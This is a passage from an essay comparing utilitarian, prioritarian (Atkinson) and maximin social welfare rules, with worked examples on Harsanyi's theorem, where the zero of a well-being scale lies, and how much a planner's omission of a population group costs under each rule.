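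A planner who measured the nine people's well-being correctly and foresaw the failure would keep the pumps running for their sake, but one who measured it by their cash income might not notice the problem until the water stopped. This premise is therefore safest when leaving people out is the objective's only error, and a planner who has missed a whole district may well have missed other things too.

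### Resources and well-being

Economists often model well-being as the logarithm of consumption, so that each doubling of consumption brings the same gain. Suppose everyone consumes the same amount, and then a tenth of the people fall to 1 percent of it. Their well-being drops by ln 100, or about 4.6, which lowers the average by 0.46. The group had only 10 percent of all consumption, but its loss lowers the average as much as a 37 percent cut in everyone's consumption would, since ln 0.63 is about −0.46.

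Giving the lost consumption to the other nine-tenths would not help much. Each of them would consume 11 percent more, but the overall welfare loss would still be equivalent to cutting everyone's consumption by 31 percent.

The logarithm has no lower limit, so this example also breaks the premise that well-being cannot fall below zero. If well-being is instead the square root of consumption, it cannot fall below zero, and the same fall in consumption takes the tenth's well-being from 1 to 0.1. Total well-being drops by 9 percent, which is within the bound, but this is as bad as cutting everyone's consumption by 17 percent. The equivalent loss of consumption can therefore exceed the group's share of resources, even when its share of well-being limits the loss of well-being.

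These curves describe how consumption turns into well-being, and the utilitarian sum then counts every unit of well-being equally. Bentham's Bulldog (2026) points out in *Egalitarianism Is False* that a few hundred dollars can double a very poor person's yearly income but not Elon Musk's. Utilitarians can therefore favour giving money to the poor without thinking that a unit of well-being matters more when a poor person gets it. A prioritarian applies a second concave function, to well-being itself.

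To separate priority for the worse off from diminishing returns, we need a case that starts from well-being. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, one treatment would raise Bernard's well-being from 2 to 4 and another would raise Chimwala's from 7 to 10. If a doctor can give only one of them, the utilitarian sum favours Chimwala, who gains 3 units to Bernard's 2. With the square root of well-being, Bernard's gain counts for 0.59 and Chimwala's for 0.52, so a prioritarian may treat Bernard. Diminishing returns cannot explain this choice, because they are already included in the well-being figures.

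Bentham's Bulldog suspects that people who would help Bernard are used to ordinary goods, where a second banana is less welcome than the first and a fiftieth is worthless, and expect well-being to work the same way. This plausibly explains the intuition, at least in cases about income, but it does not show that the intuition is mistaken. Few people have enough practice in judging units of well-being for either side to rely heavily on such cases.

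### Harsanyi's theorem

The share bound has little moral significance unless the sum is a good measure of how well things go. The classical utilitarians hardly argued for adding. Greaves, in *A reconsideration of the Harsanyi-Sen-Weymark debate on utilitarianism*, finds no justification for it in Jeremy Bentham and notes that John Stuart Mill was not even explicit that he was summing. The economist John Harsanyi offered one in *Cardinal Welfare, Individualistic Ethics, and Interpersonal Comparisons of Utility* (1955). His argument concerns prospects, which are lists of possible outcomes with their probabilities. In the modern form, which ranks prospects by how good they are instead of by preference, it has five premises:

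1. Expected utility for individuals: for each person, every outcome has a utility number, and a prospect is better for that person if the average of these numbers, weighted by probability, is higher.
2. Expected utility for society: the same holds for how good prospects are overall.
3. Ex-ante Pareto: if a prospect is at least as good as another for everyone, it is at least as good overall, and if it is also better for someone, it is better overall.
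4. Impartiality: as under Anonymity, it makes no difference who has which level of well-being.
5. Bernoulli's hypothesis: a prospect is better for a person exactly when it gives them more expected well-being.

Gustafsson and Kowalczyk (2025), in *Harsanyi's Utilitarian Theorems without Tears*, use a fruit example to show why the overall ranking must be additive. Ann likes apples, Bob likes strawberries, and both like coconuts least. Two prospects depend on a coin toss. In the first, heads gives Ann an apple and Bob a strawberry, while tails gives both a coconut. In the second, heads gives Ann an apple and Bob a coconut, while tails gives Ann a coconut and Bob a strawberry. Both prospects give Ann an even chance of an apple or a coconut, and Bob an even chance of a strawberry or a coconut. They are therefore equally good for each person and, by ex-ante Pareto, equally good overall.

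Write U for overall utility, with Ann's fruit first, and let U(coconut, coconut) be zero. Expected utility for society then gives

½ U(apple, strawberry) = ½ U(apple, coconut) + ½ U(coconut, strawberry).

Doubling both sides shows that the value of giving both people what they like equals the value of doing so for Ann alone plus the value of doing so for Bob alone. When only Ann's fruit varies, the overall ranking must agree with what is better for Ann, so U(apple, coconut) is her utility for an apple times a fixed weight. The same holds for Bob's utility. The overall value is therefore a weighted sum of individual utilities. Impartiality makes the weights equal, and under Bernoulli's hypothesis the utilities measure well-being.

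### Objections to the premises

People do not always choose as expected utility theory assumes. Harsanyi accepted that some have a "love of danger", and relied instead on the preferences they would show under ideal conditions. The philosopher Lara Buchak thinks even those preferences might not fit the theory, because a rational person may give extra weight to the worst possibilities. If such a person ranks outcomes as if they had an equal chance of being anyone, they will follow a generalized-Gini rule instead of the utilitarian sum.

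The best-known objection to expected utility for society comes from Diamond (1967), in a comment on Harsanyi's paper. The usual illustration is a single dose of medicine that two people need equally. Tossing a coin for it seems fairer than giving it to one of them outright, but expected utility for society ranks the two procedures as equal, since one person is cured either way. Karni (1996), in *Social welfare functions and fairness*, replies by including the fairness of the procedure in the description of the outcome, so that the coin toss can rank higher within Harsanyi's framework.

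The theorem's conclusion is hard to avoid by weakening the premise. Fleurbaey (2009) proved two variants that replace the premise with statewise dominance, roughly the principle that a prospect is better if its outcome is better however chance turns out. Gustafsson, Spears and Zuber (2023), in *Expectational Total Utilitarianism Is Implied by Social and Individual Dominance*, also derive expected utility for society from statewise dominance and other weak assumptions. Statewise dominance is hard to give up, but it conflicts with a strong preference for tossing the coin. If the person who gets the medicine outright also gets a tiny bonus, the outright gift has the better outcome whichever way the coin lands, unless fairness counts as part of the outcome.

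Ex-ante Pareto conflicts with concern for the worse off. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, a coin toss puts either Carlie at 80 and Dave at 20, or the reverse. Each expects 50, so if well-being follows Bernoulli's hypothesis, the toss is a better prospect for both than a guaranteed 49. Under the square root, however, guaranteeing both of them any level above 45, including 49, is better than either result of the toss. A prioritarian can point out that the planner knows someone will end up at 20, though not who. Greaves cites other critics of ex-ante Pareto, who accept that people are sovereign over their tastes but deny that their factual beliefs deserve the same deference.

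Bentham's Bulldog defends ex-ante Pareto with the case of someone who has lost their memory and thinks it 55 percent likely that their life so far went well and 45 percent likely that it went badly. They can choose a cake that they get only if it went well or one that they get only if it went badly. A prioritarian may have to recommend the cake with the lower odds, because it would go to a worse-off person. Suppose welfare is 81 if the life went well and 25 if it went badly, and the cake adds one unit. If the prioritarian values welfare by its square root, the less likely cake has an expected value of 0.045, against 0.030 for the other. This result is awkward when nobody else is involved. Some prioritarians avoid it by applying their rule only to conflicts between people.

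Impartiality needs a common scale for different people's well-being. The rest of the theorem does not provide one, because utilities that come from each person's own ranking of prospects have no shared unit. Without a common scale, as Greaves accepts, the theorem supports only a weighted sum of well-being, which leaves room for exclusion. Harsanyi's original Pareto condition applied only when everyone is indifferent, so a rule that gives a group zero weight satisfies it. The stronger version in the list above rules out zero but would still allow a weight of one hundredth. *Utilitarianism with and without expected utility* adds the practical objection that Harsanyi's theory needs more precise information about people's welfare, and about probabilities, than anyone usually has.

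Bernoulli's hypothesis has drawn the most criticism. Amartya Sen objected that Harsanyi's utilities need not be amounts of well-being. For example, if utility is the square root of well-being, the theorem's sum of utilities is a prioritarian function of well-being. Gustafsson and Kowalczyk conclude that the theorem links the right attitude to inequality with the right attitude to risk. Risk neutrality gives the utilitarian sum, and risk aversion gives a prioritarian one. If the same concave function describes both what is good for individuals under risk and how much priority the worse off should get, the prioritarian rule satisfies ex-ante Pareto and the utilitarian sum violates it.

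Risk neutrality is a strong requirement. It implies that a guaranteed life at 50 is just as good as a coin toss between 0 and 100, which the philosopher John Broome found implausible at first sight. Gustafsson and Kowalczyk suggest defending it indirectly. Harsanyi's other premises require everyone to have the same attitude to risk, and neutrality stands out because it treats gains and losses symmetrically. That seems a weak reason to accept a premise that decides between the two rules.

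Greaves defends Harsanyi in another way, arguing that "well-being" had no definite unit before decision theory, much as "twice the size" is unclear for boxes because it could refer to height or volume. Harsanyi was therefore free to choose the scale on which Bernoulli's hypothesis is true. The defence works, but only for that scale. Someone who measures well-being by asking how many years in one state are worth a year in another may get different numbers, and the theorem doesn't justify adding those.

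### Impartiality or neglect

A utilitarian can accept every figure in the four-person example and still deny that the sum neglects anyone, because it counts all four people equally. The planner neglects people by using an objective that omits them. The loss in the sum is small only when the others gain nearly as much as the omitted people lose. The utilitarian says that, for a loss of a given size, caring about who bears it would be favouritism.

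Impartiality in Harsanyi's sense is not enough to support this reply, because prioritarian functions and maximin also treat people as interchangeable. A stronger principle, Difference Comparison, would be enough. When one person gains, another loses and nobody else is affected, it favours whichever outcome gives the larger gain. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports that any ranking that satisfies this principle and the usual background conditions must be utilitarian. But the principle is unlikely to persuade anyone who would treat Bernard before Chimwala, because they already reject it.

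Michael Otsuka and Alex Voorhoeve argue that a tradeoff within one life differs from a tradeoff between two people. Suppose Anandi is equally likely to develop a severe or a slight impairment. Treating the severe one would raise her welfare from 2 to 4, and treating the slight one would raise it from 7 to 10. She has good reason to choose the treatment for the slight impairment, since she bears the risk and also stands to benefit. But if Bernard has the severe impairment and Chimwala the slight one, the same choice leaves Bernard untreated with nothing in return. Otsuka and Voorhoeve direct this argument at prioritarians, who weigh the two cases in the same way, as utilitarians also do.

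Harsanyi tested impartiality by asking what a rational person would prefer with an equal chance of being anyone. With the linear budget, serving all four people gives that person a certain 5, while serving only one gives a quarter chance of 20 and otherwise nothing. Someone who is neutral about risk is indifferent, which agrees with the utilitarian sum, since the total is 20 either way. Someone whose utility is the square root of well-being values the certain 5 at 2.24 and the gamble at 1.12, and so would reject the exclusion despite being just as impartial.

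## How the loss grows with priority to the worse off

The square root belongs to the Atkinson family of prioritarian functions, in which a single number, inequality aversion or γ, sets how much extra weight the worse off get:

- g(w) = w^(1−γ) / (1−γ) when γ is not 1
- g(w) = ln w when γ is 1

Setting γ = 0.5 gives the same ranking as adding up the square roots of w, γ = 1 gives the same ranking as the Nash product, and γ = 2 means adding up −1/w. Doubling a person's level divides the weight on a small gain to them by 2^γ, so at γ = 2 a small gain to someone at level 10 counts four times as much as the same gain to someone at level 20.

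The main argument for this family is that its rankings do not depend on the unit of well-being. *Fairness Behind a Veil of Ignorance* (Heidari, Gummadi and colleagues, 2018) sets out this argument for machine-learning researchers. If a continuous ranking satisfies anonymity, separability and a weak form of Pareto, and multiplying everybody's level of well-being by the same positive number never changes the order, then the ranking must be based on a sum of powers or a sum of logarithms. The Pigou-Dalton axiom then restricts γ to values above zero.

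### A tenth of the people at one hundredth

Suppose everyone starts at a well-being level of 1. A planner then pursues an objective that omits a share p of the people, who fall to level b while everyone else stays at 1. The equally distributed equivalent e then solves

g(e) = (1−p) × g(1) + p × g(b)

With the Atkinson function, the factor 1/(1−γ) appears in every term and cancels, which leaves e^(1−γ) = (1−p) + p × b^(1−γ). Therefore

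e = [(1−p) + p × b^(1−γ)]^(1/(1−γ))

When γ is 1, the same steps give ln e = p × ln b, so e = b^p.

The table uses b = 0.01 and compares a group that makes up a tenth of the population with one that makes up a thousandth. It also shows how far above 1 the included people would have to rise to make up for the group's fall.

| γ | One in ten: equivalent | Rise needed | One in a thousand: equivalent | Rise needed |
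|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (utilitarian sum) | 0.90 | 11% | 0.999 | 0.1% |
| 0.5 | 0.83 | 21% | 0.998 | 0.2% |
| 1 (Nash product) | 0.63 | 67% | 0.995 | 0.5% |
| 2 | 0.09 | no rise is enough | 0.91 | 11% |
| 3 | 0.03 | no rise is enough | 0.30 | no rise is enough |
| Maximin | 0.01 | no rise is enough | 0.01 | no rise is enough |

When a tenth of the people are left out, the loss grows from serious at γ = 1 to nearly total at γ = 2. At γ = 2, giving the other nine-tenths unlimited well-being would raise the equivalent only from 0.092 to 0.1. When one person in a thousand is left out, the steep drop comes at a higher γ, and a planner with γ = 2 would still accept the group's ruin in return for an 11 percent gain to everyone else.

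An Atkinson function with a high γ can still rank options differently from maximin. In an example from Heidari and colleagues, one predictive model gives five people a benefit of 0.8 each, and another gives them 0.78, 0.9, 0.92, 1.1 and 1.3. Maximin ranks the equal distribution first because 0.78 is below 0.8. An Atkinson function ranks it first only when γ exceeds about 65.

### The level at which the omitted group outweighs everyone else

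When γ is above 1, g is negative at every level and approaches zero as well-being rises. Ranking outcomes by the sum of g is then the same as minimizing a sum of penalties, in which a person at level w contributes w^(1−γ). Per head of population, the included people at level 1 contribute 1−p and the omitted group contributes p × b^(1−γ). The omitted group's penalty is the larger of the two when b is below

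(p / (1−p))^(1/(γ−1))

| γ | One in ten | One in a thousand |
|---|---|---|
| 1.1 | less than a billionth | about 10^(−30) |
| 1.5 | 0.012 | 0.000001 |
| 2 | 0.11 | 0.001 |
| 3 | 0.33 | 0.03 |
| 5 | 0.58 | 0.18 |

At γ = 3, a tenth of the population outweighs the rest once its members have a third of everyone else's well-being. At γ = 1.1, they would have to lose almost all their well-being before they outweighed the rest.

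If b is below p^(1/(γ−1)), no gain to the included people can compensate for the loss to the excluded. When everyone starts at 1, the total penalty is 1. As the included people gain without limit, their penalty shrinks towards zero, leaving only the excluded people's penalty, p × b^(1−γ). That penalty is greater than 1 whenever b is below the threshold, so the outcome is worse than the start.

*Protected Income and Inequality Aversion* (Fleurbaey and Zambrano 2024) derives this limit for individuals. Suppose Ana and Ben have equal incomes, and Ben's can rise without limit if Ana gives something up. Ana's protected income is the level below which no gain to Ben could justify pushing her. It is half her starting income when γ = 2 and about 71 percent when γ = 3. If a third person can also gain without limit, Ana's protected income at γ = 2 drops to a third of her starting income. The two-person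 results are the case p = 1/2 of the formula above, and the three-person result is the case p = 1/3.

The smaller a group's share of the population, the less protection it gets. At γ = 2, a group that makes up a tenth of the population keeps only a tenth of its starting level, and a group that makes up a thousandth keeps only a thousandth. Prioritarianism adds penalties across people, so a small group's penalty has to be very large before it outweighs the gains of many others. A prioritarian who wants firm protection for very small minorities needs a high γ or a guaranteed minimum.

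### Concavity is not enough

Every Atkinson function with γ above zero is concave, but one group's collapse need not dominate the result. If γ is below 1, a person at zero contributes exactly zero to the sum. The worst that can happen to the omitted group is b = 0, so the loss is at most

1 − (1−p)^(1/(1−γ))

If a tenth of the people are left out, this bound is 19 percent at γ = 0.5 and 65 percent at γ = 0.9. If one in a thousand is left out, it is 0.2 percent and 1 percent at the same values of γ.

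At γ = 0.99, the bound offers little reassurance. It is 99.997 percent when the group is a tenth of the people, though the loss approaches it only when the group's well-being is extremely close to zero. Even at γ = 0.9, the equivalent falls to 0.69 when the group's well-being drops from 1 to 0.01, and to 0.35 when it drops from 0.01 to zero. Losing the last 0.01 therefore lowers the equivalent more than losing the first 0.99.

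The same division holds outside the Atkinson family. If g has a finite value at the floor, the average of g stays above that value as long as some people are above the floor. The equivalent therefore stays above the floor, and the loss shrinks towards zero as the omitted share does. If g instead falls without limit as a person approaches the floor, a group of any size, even one person in a billion, can pull the equivalent as close to the floor as you like. Very small groups can therefore dominate only if the function is unbounded below. Arneson, in *Prioritarianism*, says the view is doctrinally committed only to the claim that a certain curve is concave, which alone does not settle whether the function is bounded below.

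The logarithm has no lower or upper bound, so large enough gains to the included people can always make up for the group's loss. Doubling the well-being of nine-tenths of the people offsets a 512-fold fall for the other tenth. Compensation can become impossible only if the function has an upper bound, as Atkinson functions do when γ is above 1.

Whether a function is bounded can depend on how low well-being can go. The exponential function from the two-person budget, −exp(−w), equals −1 at zero. If everyone starts at 1 and a tenth of the people fall to the lowest possible level, the equivalent drops to only 0.84 when that level is zero, but to about −7.7 when it is −10. Fleurbaey and Zambrano criticize this type of function, which economists call Kolm-Pollak, because it protects only the income above a fixed amount, so a person whose income is below that amount has no protection. They propose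 functions that protect a larger fraction of income for poorer people.

### Where zero lies

All the Atkinson calculations above assume that the omitted people have a hundredth of everyone else's well-being. That ratio has no meaning until we fix a zero point. Suppose we put zero one unit lower, so that the included people are at 2 and the omitted tenth at 1.01. Nobody's life has changed, but at γ = 2 the equivalent is now 1.82, which raises it from 0.09 to 0.82 on the old scale. A planner comparing this outcome with one in which everyone has 0.5 on the old scale would switch from preferring the equal outcome to preferring this one.

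The utilitarian sum needs only a common unit, so that a gain to one person can be compared with a loss to another. The Atkinson family also needs a zero that is not arbitrary, so that one person can meaningfully be called twice as well off as another. Economists call a scale with both features an interpersonal ratio scale. Nebel regards it as the strongest kind of scale on which anyone could plausibly measure welfare.

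Nebel (2021), in *Utils and Shmutils*, examines several ways of choosing the zero and rejects them all. Matthew Adler, who favours the Atkinson family, has set the zero at a neutral life, which puts a life of unrelieved suffering below zero. At γ = 1 the function is undefined for such a life, because negative numbers have no real logarithm. At other values of γ the results can be perverse. With γ = 3, moving a person from −1 to −2 raises their term from −0.5 to −0.125, so an outcome ranks higher when a miserable person suffers more. With γ = 2/3, the function is three times the cube root. Two people at −8 and −1 have cube roots that add up to −3. Taking a unit from the worse off and giving it to the other leaves them at −9 and 0 and raises the sum to about −2.08, so the transfer counts as an improvement.

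If the rule applied only to people whose lives are certain to stay above neutral, it would almost never apply, because nobody can be sure of that for every member of a real society.

The zero could instead mark the worst possible life. Nebel doubts that there is one, because any life of suffering could have contained more suffering. This choice is also a problem when outcomes differ in how many people exist, because with γ below 1, enough lives barely better than the worst possible one would be better than any given number of excellent lives.

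Adler has also raised the possibility of resetting the zero for each choice to the lowest level that anyone has in any option. Suppose Ann and Bob are equally miserable, and we can benefit both by 1 unit or Bob alone by 3. With zero at their current level, the options are (1, 1) and (0, 3), and helping both gives the higher sum of square roots, 2 against 1.73. If we add a third option that makes both 100 units worse off, zero moves down by 100, the original options become (101, 101) and (100, 103), and helping only Bob now gives the higher sum. Adding an option that is terrible for everyone should not change the choice between the other two.

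Nebel proposes applying the social welfare function to quantities such as "2 utils" instead of bare numbers, as physicists do with metres, so that a change of unit is not mistaken for a change in people's lives. A planner can then drop the requirement that led to the Atkinson family. A prioritarian could use −exp(−w/k), where k is an amount of well-being. Changing the unit rescales w and k together, so w/k stays the same, and moving the zero doesn't change the ranking. But someone must decide how much well-being k is, without guidance from the formalism.

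The choice of zero also affects how plausible the domination result is. If zero is a neutral life and γ is 2, reducing the omitted tenth's welfare from 0.01 to 0.0001 lowers the equivalent from 0.09 to 0.001, although each person in the group loses less than a hundredth of a unit. It is hard to believe that such a small loss could be a social catastrophe when it leaves their lives still slightly better than neutral. The result is more plausible if zero is an appalling life, but then a merely poor life is far above zero, and fewer real cases of exclusion reach the threshold.

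John Broome has questioned whether prioritarianism is distinct from utilitarianism. A utilitarian can define a new measure of well-being, v = −1/w, and add it up, which gives the same ranking as prioritarianism at γ = 2. The share bound for the utilitarian sum then fails, because v has no lower limit. Prioritarians reply, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, that w and v can differ on which of two gains is larger. A measure of well-being should be plausible on independent grounds, not adjusted to fit a moral ranking. This reply works if people can judge how large a gain in well-being is without first deciding how much it matters.

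### How much inequality aversion do people have?

Fleurbaey and Zambrano cite two surveys that put γ for income at about 3. Venmans and Groom (2021) found an average of 2.9 in a sample of students, and Hurley and colleagues (2020) found 3.27 in a representative sample from Ontario. Both asked people to choose between income distributions in which less inequality came with a lower average. The method resembles the economist Arthur Okun's "leaky bucket" thought experiment, in which some money is lost when it is transferred from rich to poor. Someone with γ = 3 would take 8 dollars from one person to give 1 dollar to another who is half as rich, with the other 7 dollars lost.

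These figures measure attitudes to income, so they don't determine γ for well-being. Someone with γ = 3 for income y ranks distributions by the sum of −1/y², apart from a constant factor. If well-being w is the square root of income, each term equals −1/w⁴, which corresponds to γ = 5 for well-being. But if well-being is −1/y², a utilitarian, with γ = 0, would give the same survey answers. Without separate evidence of how income affects well-being, an estimate of 3 is compatible with either no priority to the worse off or a great deal of it.

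The wording of the question may also affect which γ people choose. At γ = 2, it is acceptable to waste 75 percent of a very small transfer from a donor with twice the recipient's income, which sounds extreme. But Fleurbaey and Zambrano point out that a γ of at least 2 also follows from a principle that many people may find moderate. Under this principle, a transfer is acceptable if the donor loses the same percentage of income as the recipient gains and doesn't end up poorer than the recipient. They think that asking how much Ana may lose for Ben's sake pushes people towards higher values, because anyone with a γ of 1 or less must allow Ana to lose everything if Ben gains enough.

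That question has a weakness when it is about income. Most people assume a billionaire gains little from another billion, so they may refuse Ana's sacrifice on utilitarian grounds. If the question is about well-being instead, they have to imagine Ben's life becoming better without limit, which is much harder.

Philosophers' cases give a rough lower limit on γ for anyone who shares the judgements made in them. In Arneson's example, Felicity has a lifetime well-being of 10,000, and Dolores, who has been mentally ill and often homeless, has 800. A bowl of ice cream would add 3 units to Felicity's well-being and 1 to Dolores's. Arneson would give it to Dolores, which requires a γ of only about 0.43. In Parfit's version of Nagel's choice between the city and the suburb, favouring the child with the handicap requires a γ of about 1.9. Someone who agrees with both judgements and takes the numbers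 literally has accepted a γ at which a small group's collapse can outweigh everything else. But nobody chose these numbers to measure γ, and a different zero point for well-being would change both results.

Researchers use values on both sides of 1. Fleurbaey and Zambrano note that 0.5 and 1 are common in applied work on inequality, and consider the implied sacrifices hard to defend. Heidari and colleagues restrict their fairness measure to values between 0 and 1. They train a predictive model to minimize its errors while keeping the average of the transformed benefits above a chosen minimum. A minimum of 0.9 can be met even when a tenth of the people have almost no benefit, as long as everyone else has a benefit of 1.

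The choice of γ also affects how many questions a chatbot should ask. *When to Ask a Question* (Park, Donahue and Raghavan, 2026) studies a system that can ask about a user's preferences or guess them from what most people like. The system was tested on 5,000 people's rankings of ten kinds of sushi, with each question counted as 0.3 times as bad for the user as a wrong guess. The best number of questions rose from 4 at γ = 0 to 9 at γ = 5 and all 10 at γ = 10, because guesses are more often wrong for people with unusual tastes. In the paper's theoretical model, where each question is a greater burden, the best number can fall back to zero at very high values of γ, because some users may still have every remaining guess wrong however many questions they are asked.

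### Gambles that are better for everyone

Prioritarians who follow the most common rule for choices under risk may have to reject a gamble that improves everybody's prospects. This ex-ante Pareto problem, which came up with Harsanyi's theorem, gets worse as γ rises. The coin toss leaves Carlie and Dave at 80 and 20 or the reverse. Under the square root, a guaranteed level for both had to be above 45 to beat the toss, but with γ = 2, a guaranteed 33 is enough.

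Small risks of disaster produce more troubling cases. Suppose everyone is at 1 and a vaccine would raise 999 people in every 1,000 to 1.1, but the other would have a reaction that leaves them at 0.01. No one can tell in advance who will react. Each person's expected well-being with the vaccine is about 1.099, so it is a good prospect for everyone if expected well-being is what matters. A prioritarian with γ = 2 who knows how many people will react judges the outcome to be only as good as everyone being at 0.99, and so rejects the vaccine. At γ = 3, they would reject it even if the other 999 gained without limit.

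These results assume ex post prioritarianism, which transforms each person's well-being in each possible outcome, adds up the transformed levels and then averages the totals by probability. Ex ante prioritarianism instead transforms each person's expected well-being. Under that rule, the vaccine is worth giving at every γ, because it raises everyone's expected well-being.

The ex ante rule implies a strange attitude to exclusion. Suppose the planner draws lots to decide which tenth of the population to omit, and the omitted people fall to 0.01 while the rest stay at 1. Everyone expects 0.901, so under the ex ante rule the lottery is as good as 0.901 for all, however high γ is. Once the lots have been drawn, a prioritarian with γ = 2 judges the result only as good as 0.09 for all. They could therefore choose the lottery over a guaranteed 0.8 for all, knowing that they would regret it whoever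 lost.

The Stanford Encyclopedia shows that, under Bernoulli's hypothesis, every ranking that satisfies the Pigou-Dalton axiom must violate either ex-ante Pareto or statewise dominance. Prioritarians can therefore fairly answer egalitarian critics that egalitarians face the same dilemma. But a utilitarian can accept both ex-ante Pareto and statewise dominance, and will count the conflict as a reason to give up Pigou-Dalton.

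A more promising reply is to drop Bernoulli's hypothesis. The conflict with ex-ante Pareto disappears if people's caution about their own prospects follows the same curve as the priority for the worse off. At γ = 3, though, people would have to be so cautious that no possible gain would justify taking a 1 in 10,000 risk of falling from 1 to 0.01. Few people are that careful with their own lives, so this reply is more convincing at low values of γ than at those needed for domination.

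Some prioritarians, including the philosopher Nils Holtug, judge choices by the outcomes they actually lead to. On this view, Carlie's interests depend on whether she ends up at 80 or at 20, and her expectation of 50 doesn't matter in itself. That removes the premise of the objection, but the official deciding on the vaccine still needs a way to choose before anyone knows the outcome.

### One person with two possible futures

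In the case of Anandi, who will develop either a severe or a slight impairment, nobody else's interests are at stake. Treating the severe one gives her an even chance of a welfare level of 4 or 7, an expected 5.5, and treating the slight one gives her an even chance of 2 or 10, an expected 6. Yet ex post prioritarianism, using the square root of welfare, favours treating the severe impairment, by 2.323 to 2.288. Otsuka and Voorhoeve object that this overrides the choice that is best for her for the sake of fairness, when there is no one else to be fair to.

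The ranking changes at a γ of about 0.38. A prioritarian switches from helping Chimwala to helping Bernard at the same value, because the same four levels enter the sum in both cases.

The Stanford Encyclopedia gives several replies. One is that prioritarians can restrict their rule to conflicts between people and choose Anandi's treatment according to her own interests. This fits exclusion well, since the omitted group loses and others gain, but prioritarians would then have to explain why the weight of a benefit should depend on whether someone else is affected. Parfit suggested combining the ex post and ex ante rules, which would give some weight to Anandi's expectations without ignoring how badly off she might end up.

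Others accept the ex post verdict. Suppose a boy, Friedrich, might have a bad life or a good one, and would get the same 5-unit benefit in either. Holtug finds it plausible that the benefit would matter more morally in the bad life. If so, the moral ranking of Anandi's treatments can reasonably differ from the prudential one. Otsuka and Voorhoeve would presumably answer that someone choosing on Anandi's behalf should be guided by what is good for her.

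A third rule for risk takes the equally distributed equivalent of each possible outcome and averages those. With only one person, the equivalent is that person's level, so the rule recommends treating Anandi's slight impairment, as she would want. However, the rule is not separable. Suppose a stranger has a well-being of 100, which neither treatment affects. With the square root, the average for the two people is 37.99 if Anandi has the treatment for the severe impairment and 37.94 if she has the other. Including the stranger in the objective therefore means that her doctor would have to treat the severe impairment instead of the slight one.

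## When the worst-off person decides everything

At any finite γ, the loss from leaving people out depends on how many are left out. Suppose everyone starts at 1 and γ = 5. If a tenth of the people fall to 0.1, the equally distributed equivalent drops to 0.18. If only one person in a million falls that far, it drops by a quarter of one percent. Under maximin it drops to 0.1 in both cases. Once the omitted people are the worst off, their number makes no difference, and no gain to anyone else can make up for their loss.

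Some omissions don't lower maximin welfare, though. If the lowest level in a city is already 5, an omitted person can fall from 60 to 6 without changing it, and so can everyone else in their district. Leximin counts these losses, but only as tie-breakers. If everyone else is at 60, it ranks one person at 5 above two people at 5, but it also ranks a million people at 5 above a single person at 4.99.

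### Rawls and Harsanyi

Maximin is well known largely because of John Rawls's *A Theory of Justice* (1971). Rawls asked which principles people would choose for their society if they did not know their own class, talents or aims in life, a situation he called the original position. He gave three reasons for them to judge each principle by its worst possible result. They have no basis for estimating how likely they are to end up rich or poor. They can secure a decent minimum, and care little about what they might gain beyond it. And other principles could leave them with a life they could not accept.

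Rawls's difference principle is much narrower than maximin applied to well-being. It permits inequalities in income and wealth only if they benefit the least advantaged as much as possible. It applies to a society's basic institutions, not to each decision, and it comes after equal basic liberties and fair equality of opportunity. The least advantaged are a group, such as unskilled workers, not one unlucky person. Rawls also measured people's situations by primary goods, things people need whatever their aims, such as rights, opportunities and income. In a passage quoted by Fleurbaey, he says that ranking the principles simplifies this measure, because when everyone has the same liberties, nobody has to weigh those liberties against other goods.

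Harsanyi (1975), in *Can the Maximin Principle Serve as a Basis for Morality?*, replied that maximin leads to absurd decisions. Suppose someone in New York is offered a tedious, badly paid job there and an excellent one in Chicago, but would have to fly to Chicago to take the better job. The plane might crash, so under maximin they should stay in New York, however small the risk. Harsanyi thought that people in the original position should instead assume they have an equal chance of being anyone. He argued that choosing by the worst case amounts to acting as if one were almost certain to be the worst-off person.

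He also gave the example of two patients who have pneumonia when there is enough antibiotic for only one. One is otherwise healthy, while the other has terminal cancer and would gain a few months. A doctor who gives priority to the worst off must treat the cancer patient. Rawls replied to such cases that he had not proposed maximin for small-scale decisions. Harsanyi found it implausible that basic moral principles should change with the number of people involved.

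Moehler (2018), in *The Rawls-Harsanyi dispute*, argues that Rawls and Harsanyi disagree more about moral ideals than about decision theory. On his reading, Rawls leaves out probabilities to model autonomy, reciprocity and impartiality, while Harsanyi uses equal chances to express an ideal of impersonality. The plane example supports this reading. The traveller who takes the risk might also get the better job, but people a planner has already omitted get nothing in return for their loss. Harsanyi's argument is therefore stronger against maximin as a rule for personal risks than as a rule for exclusion.

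### Tiny gains and hopeless cases

Maximin and leximin both count a policy as an improvement if it raises the worst-off person's welfare from 5 to 5.01 and lowers ten million others from 60 to 6. *Lexitarian Population Ethics* (Rusonik, Samuelson and Gilboa, 2026) gives a similar example with food. If the poorest person lives on 400 grams of rice a day, no amount of food for millions of others could justify reducing this to 390 grams.

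Rawls did not think just institutions would present such choices. That is a reasonable reply for a theory of institutions, where the fortunes of large groups tend to be linked. It is weaker for a planner who searches a huge number of possible plans, because the search may well find one that gives the worst-off person a tiny gain but leaves everyone else far worse off.

The opposite problem arises when no policy can help the worst-off person. Suppose a patient with an incurable illness will be at 1 whatever the planner does, and there are three policies:

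- Policy A puts everyone else at 60.
- Policy B puts everyone else at 10.
- Policy C puts most other people at 60, but omits a tenth of the population, who fall to 2.

Maximin ranks A, B and C as equal because the minimum is 1 in each. With the patient present, the rule therefore doesn't protect the omitted tenth as it otherwise would. Leximin breaks the tie by comparing the second-worst-off person, and ranks A first, B second and C last.

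A maximin planner could get the same ranking by leaving the patient out of the count, which is uncomfortable for a rule meant to protect the worst off. A planner who did this would have no reason to provide a treatment if one were later found. Leximin avoids this problem because it is separable, meaning that people unaffected by a choice between policies don't change how those policies rank. The planner can therefore keep the patient in the objective. Rawls set such cases aside by assuming that everyone's needs fall within a normal range.

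### Two kinds of tyranny

The philosopher T. M. Scanlon describes an accident at a television station in which electrical equipment has fallen on Jones's arm and is giving him extremely painful shocks. Rescuing him means interrupting a World Cup match for fifteen minutes. Scanlon thinks we should rescue him at once, however many people are watching. Any prioritarian function adds up the viewers' small losses, so it will rank waiting above rescuing him immediately if the audience is large enough.

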